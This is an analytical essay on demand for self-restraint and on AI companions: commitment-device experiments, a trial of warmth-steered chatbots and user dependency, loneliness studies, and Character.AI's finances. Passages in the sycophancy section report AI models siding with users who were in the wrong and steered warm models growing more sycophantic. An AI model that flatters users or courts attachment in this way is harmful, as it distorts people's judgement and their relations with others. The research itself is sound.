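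GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Wegovy for weight loss, make people less hungry by imitating a gut hormone. Demand has been enormous, including from people who pay for the drugs themselves. Most users inject them once a week, so someone who takes a dose on Sunday will want less food on Tuesday night and can't reverse the decision by then. These conditions are close to ideal for choosing in advance. The drug also spares people the effort of resisting temptation by weakening the temptation itself.

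Not all of this spending is for self-control. Many people take these drugs for diabetes, and others want to be thinner and would take any pill that worked. The drugs also came from drug companies, which lose nothing when people eat less, and not from the companies that sell tempting food. If people start paying for help limiting their use of AI companions, that help may likewise come from someone other than the companion's maker.

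### Paying to stop smoking

Several experiments have tested whether people will put up money to restrain themselves. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account that paid no interest. A smoker opened it with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and for six months could add money but not withdraw any. The smoker then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

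Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed up. Although 73% said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, only 18% wanted to stop now. Convenience also mattered, as 12% signed up when a bank employee visited each week to collect deposits, compared with 4% when customers had to go to a branch. By the end, the average customer had deposited about $11, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Two thirds of customers failed the test and lost their money.

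Even so, the offer seems to have helped. Giné and his co-authors tested people again after a year, with little warning and no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass than those who hadn't, an increase of more than a third.

The contract can't explain the whole gap between smokers who were offered it and those who weren't. In the largest round of the experiment, 11.5% of the smokers offered the contract passed the later test, compared with 8.5% of the comparison group, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker. Fewer than 10% of those offered the contract signed it, so it would have had to make almost a third of the signers quit to produce the three-point gap, but only 18% of them passed. The rest of the gap must come from chance or, as Giné and his co-authors suggest is possible, from smokers whom the offer encouraged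 to try quitting without signing.

The smokers who most needed help may also have been the least likely to sign. Of those who signed, 74% had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. Signers were also less likely to smell of cigarettes, but they reported smoking as many a day as those who declined, so the evidence is mixed.

Another group of smokers were offered free cards to carry, showing the damage that smoking does. Almost everyone took one, but a year later only 6% were using them to avoid smoking, and the cards had no clear effect on quitting. A company could truthfully say that 99% of its customers had accepted a free tool like this, but that would be weak evidence that they used it or that it helped them.

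### Paying to stay sober

Schilbach found much stronger demand among the rickshaw drivers in Chennai. He asked 229 of them to visit an office every evening for three weeks and take a breath test. One group received 90 rupees ($1.50) a visit whatever the result. Another received 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober. A third group tried the sobriety payments for three days and then chose each week between those payments and a fixed amount.

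A man who chooses the sobriety payments over a fixed 90 rupees might just expect to be sober most evenings and earn more. So Schilbach also offered fixed payments of 120 and 150 rupees. The sobriety payments could never earn a man more than the fixed 120, and would pay him 60 rupees less whenever he arrived drunk, but about half the men still chose them. Choosing them over the fixed 150 would cost a man at least 30 rupees a day, a tenth of his usual earnings. About a third chose them anyway, which a rational addict would never do.

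The payments increased the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or a third. But the men drank almost as much overall, because most of those who responded put off drinking until after the test. Smokers of light cigarettes also satisfied a measurement without changing much else. Men with the sobriety payments still saved over 50% more at the study office than men who received similar sums unconditionally, apparently because they made decisions about money while sober. Schilbach found no clear change in their earnings.

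He suggests several reasons why the men were so willing to pay. They had been drinking for more than a decade on average and knew the harm it did them. They had also tried the payments before choosing, and men with more experience of the payments were more likely to want them. And they were giving up money from a study, which may have been easier than giving up wages.

Few other experiments have found anything similar. Schilbach compares his results with earlier studies, some of which offered people a restriction both for free and at a price. Even when a restriction was free to take up, people could later lose money or flexibility because of it.

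| Who, and what they could restrict | Took it free | Took it at a price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students, work tasks | 59% | 9% | $0.25 |
| American students, another work task | 45% | 21% | $0.22 |
| American students, a third work task | 48% | 24% | $1 |
| American students, gaming | 79% | 10% | Any amount above zero |
| Kenyan dairy farmers, saving | 91% | 86% | 15% of their milk price |

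The farmers accepted a lower price for their milk in return for less frequent payments, which helped them save. They and the rickshaw drivers had a lot at stake and long experience of the problem. Most of the students had little of either, and a 25-cent charge put off most of those who had wanted a restriction. The gaming result, where the share fell from 79% to 10%, is probably the closest to chatbots.

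### What take-up can and can't tell us

Even high take-up may not show that people understand their own self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of an American gym. Each member chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went at least 8 times in the next four weeks, and made the same choice for targets of 12 and 16 visits. Between 32% and 64% chose the conditional payment, depending on the target. Taken alone, this would look like strong demand for help with self-control.

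They then offered the same people $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Someone trying to exercise more gains nothing from this contract, which can only lose them money or discourage them from going. Yet 27% to 34% chose it. Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often.

The researchers ruled out misreading of the offers as the explanation. More likely, people find it hard to work out what a conditional payment is worth to them and value it too high or too low, and some may feel they ought to say yes. Whether members took a contract to go more often was also unrelated to how present-biased they were, or knew themselves to be. The average member had a beta of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. When the researchers told members that people at their gym tend to overestimate how often they will go, fewer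 wanted the contracts, perhaps because they could now see themselves missing the target. They were probably right to be wary. Members who signed up were $8 to $19 worse off on average, partly because many missed the target and lost the $80.

Similarly, in a savings experiment by John, customers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55% broke the plan and lost money.

This weakens the evidence from any study in which people accept a restriction at no charge. It matters less for the phone limits in the 2020 social media experiment, because those who wanted to cut down set tighter limits and their use did fall. Schilbach didn't offer to pay his drivers for arriving drunk, so we can't be sure how many of their choices were errors. But he checked that they understood the offers, and demand didn't fall as they gained experience, as we would expect it to if they had been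 choosing by mistake.

### Why so few companies sell restraint

If many people would benefit from restraint, companies ought to be making money by selling it. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) asks why so few do, and notes that hardly any commitment products have appeared without help from behavioural economists or their students. The best-known seller of commitment contracts, stickK, was founded by two academics and a student.

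Laibson's answer is that restraint is often worth less than it seems, even to someone who knows they are present-biased. He imagines a person with an hour-long chore to do. The hour costs her $20 on average, but the cost varies at random from day to day by up to some amount *h* in either direction. Each day of delay costs her *L*. She can commit herself to doing it tomorrow, or leave it open. If committing is free, she will want to do so only when

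(h − 20(1 − β)) / (2 − β) < L < (h + 20(1 − β)) / β

Suppose *h* is $20, so the hour costs her anything from nothing to $40, and beta is 0.7. She will commit only if each day of delay costs between about $11 and $37. She would do the chore at once anyway if delay cost more, and would rather wait for a convenient day if it cost less.

In Laibson's own example, a present-biased person loses $5 for each day she delays an hour-long chore, or $1,825 over a year, yet committing to do it tomorrow would cost her about $4 more on average than not committing. Without a commitment, she does the chore on the first day when the hour costs less than about $14.70, and her expected total cost, including delays, is about $16. Committing to tomorrow would cost her $20 on average, because tomorrow might be a terrible day. If she had no present bias, she would wait for a day when the hour costs less than $20,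 and her expected total cost would be $15, so her bias costs her only about a dollar.

If she underestimates her bias and thinks beta is 0.85, the range in which she will commit shrinks to between $15 and $27. If setting up the commitment costs her $5 in money and trouble, the range disappears, even if she understands her bias perfectly.

A one-time chore is not much like a nightly habit. Losing sleep every night to an hour with a companion could do far more than a dollar's worth of damage, and Laibson says the value of commitment will vary from case to case. But users of companions also have reasons to value flexibility. His conclusion fits most of the experiments. People will often accept restraint that is free and easy to set up, but a small price puts most of them off. A company could therefore build in good limits that many people would use, but it is unlikely to earn much by selling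 them separately.

People may also end up with restraint without looking for it. In *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium*, Laibson argues that even naive people may join a restrictive organisation because its members have done well there, without realising that the restrictions are the reason. Someone could likewise choose an assistant because friends who have used it for a year are glad they did. This works only if the friends can tell whether the assistant did them good, which smokers of light cigarettes could not do.

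## Do people keep wanting companions they like less?

The British trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether people can keep wanting a chatbot while liking it less, as can happen with addictive drugs. Participants talked to a chatbot for a month, and the researchers tracked how much they liked it and how sorry they were to stop.

### Five versions of one chatbot

The trial ran from April to June 2025. Kirk and her co-authors signed up 2,028 UK adults for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started reached the end. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

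Everyone talked to Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. The researchers made five versions that differed in relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a personal bond. The warmest version claimed to have feelings and experiences, confided in users and showed an interest in their lives. The coldest was formal and distant.

The researchers made the versions by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in many steps before it writes each word. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, partway through can push its writing towards a particular trait. To find the right vector, the researchers used almost 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more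 likely. They then added it at full strength for the warmest version and at half strength for a moderately warm one, left the middle version unchanged, and subtracted it at half or full strength for the two cold ones.

Giving the models written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering them, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

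The steering did little damage to the model's coherence or its scores on most standard tests, but warmer settings made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tested to 89% at the warmest, both slightly outside the range they used with participants. People who preferred the warm versions may therefore have liked being agreed with as well as the warmth.

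The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. Half of the participants had a model that could remember earlier conversations, but the memory made little difference to how much they liked the model.

### Less liking, more attachment

After each conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Only about half of the narrowing therefore came from participants liking the warm versions less, a drop of roughly three points over the month. Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

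Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through what they call separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Agreement averaged 6 points higher for the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all five versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was fastest with the warmer versions.

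By the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek out AI companionship in future, though a single session had no such effect. They saw their AI more as a friend and less as a tool, and were slightly more likely to believe that AI systems are really conscious. A month of use had therefore changed some of the beliefs people would use to judge whether a companion was good for them.

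At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. Some of them may just have been polite. The moderately warm version drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew many, so the warm and cold versions did not differ clearly on average.

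The moderately warm version attracted participants most on almost every measure. They found it the most engaging, grew the most attached to it and came away wanting the most AI companionship in future. The warmest version put some people off. Companies seem to be moving towards moderate warmth. Kirk and her co-authors scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was slightly more than halfway from the unaltered Llama to the moderately warm version.

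### One extra case per 23 people

The researchers estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting the AI, then grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell, because averages can't show whether the same people were liking the AI less and wanting it more.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The largest group came to like and want the AI more, as people do with most things they enjoy. The 23% who wanted it more but liked it less fit the pattern that addiction theory predicts, and Kirk and colleagues describe them as showing signs of dependency.

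To estimate how far warmth was responsible for the pattern, the paper uses a measure from medicine called the number needed to harm. It was 23, meaning that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the odds that the paper reports, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with a cold one.

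Most of the people who showed signs of dependency on a warm chatbot would therefore probably have shown them with a cold one too. Sadness rose for everyone toward the end of the study, and the method counted any rise or fall, however small. The result is also statistically fragile. The researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, but testing for a change in either direction would have given about 0.05. The evidence is stronger for people who had emotional conversations with a warm version, which is closest to how people use real companions. About 27% of them showed signs of dependency, compared with 18%, so the number needed to harm was 11.

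### No better off after a month

The researchers measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the four weeks. People who used warm versions ended up no better or worse off than people who used cold ones. For emotional health, the estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood right after each conversation, but that advantage shrank over the month.

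People who discussed their feelings for a month finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy debaters were a little better off, so the gap doesn't show that talking about feelings did harm. The comparison with the one-session group is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single session, and different kinds of people may have signed up for each.

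Other features of the trial limit how far its results apply to real companions. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour to come back, so the trial couldn't show whether people would lose control of their use or quit. Participants spent ten minutes a day with the chatbot, far less than devoted users spend. They came from the general population, not from people who had sought out a companion, and the model was already old. The trial also didn't test what happens when a chatbot pleads with users who try to leave, as a commercial companion might.

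Based on these results, a company deciding which version to sell would choose a warm one by a wide margin if it asked people after one session, and by a small margin if it asked after twenty. The small lead might not matter much if the cold version had another advantage, such as being more accurate. Waiting a month would therefore correct much of the error in first impressions without reversing the choice. A company that tracked how attached people became would choose the moderately warm version with more confidence, but it would not learn from that whether people were better off.

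Consumers rejected the most clingy companions, so companies have no commercial reason to make them that clingy. But the level of warmth people like most also leaves them most attached.

### What randomised trials find about loneliness

Kirk's trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones. That comparison doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, which seems to depend on how long researchers wait before asking.

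De Freitas's experiments found that, straight after a conversation, a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review on an app maker's website, accepts that result for short sessions but reports that heavier use over months is associated with more loneliness.

There is less evidence that companions relieve loneliness after two weeks. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes what appears to be the student texting experiment that De Freitas also discusses. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia gave nearly 300 first-semester students one of three daily tasks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a companion designed to be as supportive as possible, or writing one sentence about their day in a private journal. Only the students who texted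 a person were measurably less lonely at the end. Those with the companion did no better than those with the journal.

These results are compatible because a companion can make someone feel better every evening without making them any less lonely by the end of the two weeks.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to discuss different kinds of topics for four weeks. In the revised version of the paper, neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people or dependence on the AI. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results.

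That last finding doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, though people often cite it as if it did. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but let participants decide how much to use it, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk to it for longer.

The best causal evidence on the effects of using AI comes from an experiment that took it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and half for a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. Participants also reported seeing more people in person, with no clear change in how long they worked.

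This result is surprising because few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Others reported having more free time or feeling more present in conversations. An assistant that people don't think of as a companion can evidently replace some human company by answering questions that people used to ask each other.

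The effect was small, though, and Zhao and colleagues found no change in mood or broader well-being during the two weeks. In written answers at the end, 42% of those who had gone without AI said their social lives had changed little or not at all, about as many as said they had improved. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The researchers accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who value it most.

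Among the 442 people who answered the survey two weeks after everyone had regained access, the group that had gone without was still less lonely. That group also reported using AI less than the other group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. If people had discovered that they were better off with less AI and cut back, the records should have shown it. They may not have noticed such a small change in loneliness, or they may have noticed and decided that the help with their work was worth being slightly lonelier.

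Kirk's and Zhao's results are compatible, even though only Zhao's trial found an effect on social health. Everyone in Kirk's trial used AI, and the warm and cold versions took up the same ten minutes a day, so neither version could displace more human company than the other.

### People who use companions for a year

No trial has assigned people to a companion for a year, so the evidence for longer periods is correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and to use it more for company and confide in it more. Those still heavily engaged had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt at the start.

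Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this link to in-person contact. People who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once they accounted for in-person contact, the remaining link between engagement and well-being was not statistically significant.

We would expect this if companions crowd out friends, but also if people who lose touch with their friends turn to companions. The researchers measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as that year's chatbot use, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who moved to a new city in March might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more by September, even if the chatbot did them no harm. Another study that Moen reports followed more than 2,000 adults for twelve months and found that people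 who used chatbots more for company were lonelier later, and that lonelier people used chatbots more later.

The associations in Zhang's study are also small, and 63% of the original participants did not take part in the second survey. Most of the dropouts had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Participants who had used Character.AI more intensively, or had been happier, were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure, but they can't know how the people who dropped out were doing.

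Of the study's 439 participants, 108 had stopped using Character.AI by the second survey a year later, so its hold on users is limited. Intensive users were more likely to stay, but using it for company or confiding in it made no clear difference. Among the 331 who stayed, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 at the start to 217 a year later. Many of them had evidently not set out to find a companion, so their original choice of product is weak evidence of whether they wanted one.

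SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) covers a related study with the same lead author, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. Users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The study appears to have surveyed users only once, so it cannot show whether confiding in a chatbot made them unhappy or whether those who were already unhappy confided more.

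### Advice that takes the user's side

The evidence that people prefer something that may not be good for them is clearer for flattery than for warmth. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

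Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot took their side. Compared with the others, these people rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the experiments with imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. Those who had read a sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault in 50% of their messages, compared with 75% for the others.

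Knowing about flattery may not protect people from it. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, Cheng and her co-authors told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from AI. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from AI, but it swayed them just as much. Users may be partially naive about flattery, as gym members are about how often they will exercise.

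The experiments have a serious weakness because they never compared the flattering chatbot with one that weighed up both sides. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. They had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

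Participants preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that condemned them, by a fairly modest margin. They might prefer to both a chatbot that tactfully told them they were partly at fault. That chatbot would be the real competitor to a flattering assistant, and the experiments don't show how much people would like it.

The results don't show that people were mistaken, either. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had judged that the person was in the wrong, but in the live experiment people described their own conflicts. The researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also collected ratings immediately after the conversation. To know whether users would endorse the advice on reflection, researchers would have to ask them a month later, once it was clear whether they had made up with the other person.

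Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their evidence supports part of this conclusion. People rate flattering responses higher in the moment, and developers train models on such ratings. But the preference for warmth in Kirk's trial shrank by 62% in a month, and the preference for flattery might also shrink after the same chatbot had repeatedly agreed with people. No experiment in this group has lasted long enough to show whether it does.

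Warmth and flattery often occur together, as they did in Kirk's steered models, but they have different effects. When Cheng and her co-authors varied how friendly the answers sounded without changing the verdict, people's judgement of the dispute did not change. A company could therefore keep a companion's friendly manner, which users like, and still train it to disagree with them.

### Superstimulus, addiction or snack?

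Kirk's trial didn't compare chatbots with people, so it can't show whether a companion is a superstimulus. Experiments that did make the comparison give little support to the idea, because companions didn't relieve loneliness better than a stranger did, as a superstimulus should have. But these experiments measured relief rather than attraction, and people might still be drawn to something that helps them less.

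Most people prefer moderate warmth to extreme warmth. This isn't strong evidence against the idea, since gulls don't necessarily prefer unlimited exaggeration either. But it does mean that a company can't keep making a companion more compelling just by making it warmer.

Yutong Zhang, the lead author of both Character.AI studies, called AI companionship a "social snack", according to SmarterArticles, and said it could even be junk food, because it is an appealing short-term fix that lacks what people need in the long run. A snack can spoil someone's appetite for a better dinner just by being available first, and a chatbot is nearly always available. This fits the results of Zhao's experiment, in which people saw more of others once they could no longer take a question to ChatGPT. It also suggests that convenience may matter more than any feature of a companion's personality, and customers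 demand convenience from every product.

"Addiction" fits a minority at most. People with severe addictions carry on despite damage to their health or livelihood, and find it hard to stop. Kirk and colleagues found no damage on average, and they didn't test whether participants could stop. A stronger dose increased attachment only up to a point, whereas drug dependence typically grows with the dose. Kirk and colleagues think "displacement" better describes what they saw, in which people spend time on something that does them no particular good at the expense of something that might. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes a survey in which people who seemed dependent on chatbots reported more depression and anxiety, but the strength of the link varied with what they used the chatbots for.

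None of this rules out serious harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users and reports of mental health crises. If a companion seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial of 2,000 people would include two such users on average, and ten supervised minutes a day might not harm even them. An average effect of zero could mean that a companion had no effect on anybody or that it helped some people as much as it hurt others.

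That possibility is also a reason to take users seriously when they say a companion has helped them. In Kirk's trial, 93% of participants said they enjoyed taking part, and about twice as many people came to like and want the AI more as showed signs of dependency. After a year, 42% of the continuing Character.AI users in Zhang's study described their chatbots as a supportive companion, the most common description. Kirk and colleagues also cite studies in which users credited chatbots with lifting their mood or easing suicidal thoughts. Someone who says a chatbot helped them through a terrible night may well be right, and an average from a general sample can't disprove it.

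The comparison with a human stranger can also be unfair to companions. The researchers found partners for the students who became less lonely, and those partners had agreed to text back every day. Most lonely people have no such partner, so their choice is between a companion and something like the journal. The companion did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. But people may value a companion the way they value novels and films, without expecting to be less lonely a fortnight later. Those who subscribe hoping for lasting relief from loneliness are paying for a benefit that researchers did not find in these trials.

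## Does engagement pay AI companies?

Social media users write posts for free, and the platform can show one post to a million people for a tiny fraction of a cent each. A chatbot has to generate each reply for a single person, repeating its calculations on expensive chips for every word. It also has to take account of the conversation so far, so replies tend to cost more as a conversation goes on. When someone spends an extra hour on Instagram, Meta earns more advertising revenue at hardly any cost. An extra hour with an AI companion costs its maker money, and whether the company recovers it depends on how it charges.

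### How the price changes the incentive

The table below uses invented prices. A light user sends 20 messages a day, or 600 a month, and a heavy user sends 200 a day, or 6,000 a month. Each reply costs the company 0.1 cents, or 0.02 cents once computing gets cheaper. The company can charge $10 a month, show free users an advert that earns it 0.5 cents after every ten messages, or sell messages at 0.5 cents each.

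| Monthly profit from one user | Light user, reply costs 0.1¢ | Heavy user, reply costs 0.1¢ | Light user, reply costs 0.02¢ | Heavy user, reply costs 0.02¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $9.40 | $4.00 | $9.88 | $8.80 |
| Advertising | −$0.30 | −$3.00 | $0.18 | $1.80 |
| Paid messages | $2.40 | $24.00 | $2.88 | $28.80 |

Under a flat subscription, the most profitable customer in any month is someone who pays but rarely chats, like the gym members who seldom went. At the higher cost per message, a user who sends more than about 333 messages a day costs the company more than the $10 fee. The company can respond by capping messages or moving heavy users to a cheaper model. A cap might help some users get to bed earlier, but the company sets it to suit its budget and can raise it when computing gets cheaper.

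But keeping people subscribed can be worth the cost of their messages. At the higher cost, a heavy user who subscribes for a year brings in $48 of profit, while a light user who cancels after two months brings in $18.80.

Advertising makes heavy use profitable only if the adverts earn more than the replies around them cost to generate. At the higher cost, the company loses money on every free user and loses most on the heaviest, so it has a financial incentive to get them to chat less or subscribe. At the lower cost, it earns ten times as much from the heavy user as from the light one. In-app purchases, such as extra messages or gifts for a character, link revenue to use most closely, much as in gambling.

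Developers who build products on another company's model usually pay by the amount of text. The model's maker earns more when replies are longer, but its customers are mostly businesses that see the bill and can test whether a cheaper rival works well enough. A companion start-up that rents its model this way has to pay for each extra message, so it needs adverts or purchases to profit from long conversations.

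Assistants increasingly combine these models. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that adverts would not influence answers and that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Not optimising for time spent may cost OpenAI less revenue than it would cost a social media company. Advertisers pay most to reach people who are about to buy something, so a two-minute question about tents can be worth more than an hour's conversation about someone's day. Search engines make a lot of money from people who leave quickly. An assistant funded by adverts has less reason to keep people talking than to steer them towards a purchase. Few conversations with a companion involve a purchase, so its advertising income depends more on how many adverts each user sees.

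Personal agents, which carry out errands for their owners, further weaken the link between a company's profit and its users' attention. An agent's computing cost depends on the work it does while the owner is elsewhere, so a company that charges a monthly fee gains little by holding the owner's attention. If the company took a commission on purchases, however, it would have a reason to encourage the owner to buy more.

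### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI is the best-documented case of a companion company with high engagement. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a declaration about its finances. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (404 Media, 2026) reports on the declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures.

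The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, or about 50 cents for each of its more than 20 million monthly users. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, or at most 27 cents per user.

These figures come from different dates. The computing figure is an average for 2025, the revenue figure is a peak, and the number of users is a round number. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) also reports that monthly revenue had exceeded $5.3 million, without calling that the peak. The 50 cents probably overstates what conversations cost, because some of the computing presumably went into developing models, which costs the same however much people chat. By 2026 the gap had narrowed. From January to August the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. If it still had 20 million users, that was 35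 cents each.

The average also hides large differences between users. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025), whose son Sewell died after using Character.AI, cited public reports that users spend an average of more than two hours a day on it. If all 20 million monthly users did that, 50 cents would have paid for about sixty hours of conversation. More likely, the two-hour figure describes regular users, who cost far more than 50 cents each, and most of the 20 million use it only occasionally.

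Few of the company's users paid. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month and at times fell below $1 million. A subscription cost about $10 a month, so at the peak the company had around 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of its users.

The company therefore introduced adverts in the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026 to earn money from people who would not subscribe. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million, so at least $2.5 million of the $5.3 million must have come from other sources. Adverts and purchases seem to have nearly doubled what the company could earn, and they gave it more reason to want long conversations. The pessimistic view of the market predicts this kind of change. But the company made it while losing money on its users, and a profitable company might have felt less pressure to do so.

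Adams told the court that the company also cut costs by using cheaper chips, reducing its staff and adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. Koebler, who says the savings were not enough, calls the result of these cuts "enshittification", which means making a product worse to get more money from its existing users.

Engagement helped Character.AI raise money from investors, who put in $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. A company can pursue engagement that loses money on every message as long as investors fund its growth in the hope of later profits. Character.AI's engagement may have attracted enough investment to cover its losses until investors stopped providing cash.

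### How much of the loss came from lawsuits

Character.ai blamed its failure on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its bankruptcy announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

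The accounts suggest that the company was losing money even before legal costs. Besides the $7 million a month on computing, it spent about $2.5 million a month on staff in the first eight months of 2026. Together, these costs exceeded its best month's revenue by $4.2 million. This is consistent with Koebler's report that the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

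By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month. If revenue was then at its peak, costs other than computing and staff, including legal bills, app-store fees and marketing, were between $3.8 million and $4.8 million a month. If revenue was lower, these other costs must have been lower too. They therefore came to at most about 24 cents per user, nearly as much as each user brought in. Legal costs could have been a serious burden without being the main reason the company failed.

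Companion apps may still be able to make money even though one failed. PYMNTS reports that they earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. That is $50 million a month, and Character.AI could have received only about a tenth of it. An app with fewer free users, a cheaper model or a higher price could be profitable on the same amount of conversation, but we can't tell from revenue alone how many apps are profitable.

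### If computing gets cheaper

Character.AI cut its monthly computing bill by about half, from $13.8 million in 2024 to $7 million in 2026. But it was losing $8–9 million a month, so even with free computing it would have lost $1–2 million a month.

Cheaper computing would change which conversations AI companies want. In the invented example, cutting the cost of a reply from 0.1 to 0.02 cents turns a $3 monthly loss on a heavy free user into a $1.80 profit. The cost of replies gives AI companies one commercial reason to keep conversations short that social media companies never had, and that reason weakens as computing gets cheaper. The most worrying combination would be free companions, cheap replies and plenty of advertisers.

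Cheaper replies would also help a rival that wanted to sell a companion not designed to maximize engagement. At the lower price, the heavy user costs $1.20 a month instead of $6, so a company could charge $2 or $3 for an assistant without adverts and still make a profit. People could also run a companion on their own phone or computer, where no company would track how long they used it. Someone choosing between such a companion and a free app with adverts would still need to know why the difference matters, as in the models of naive buyers.

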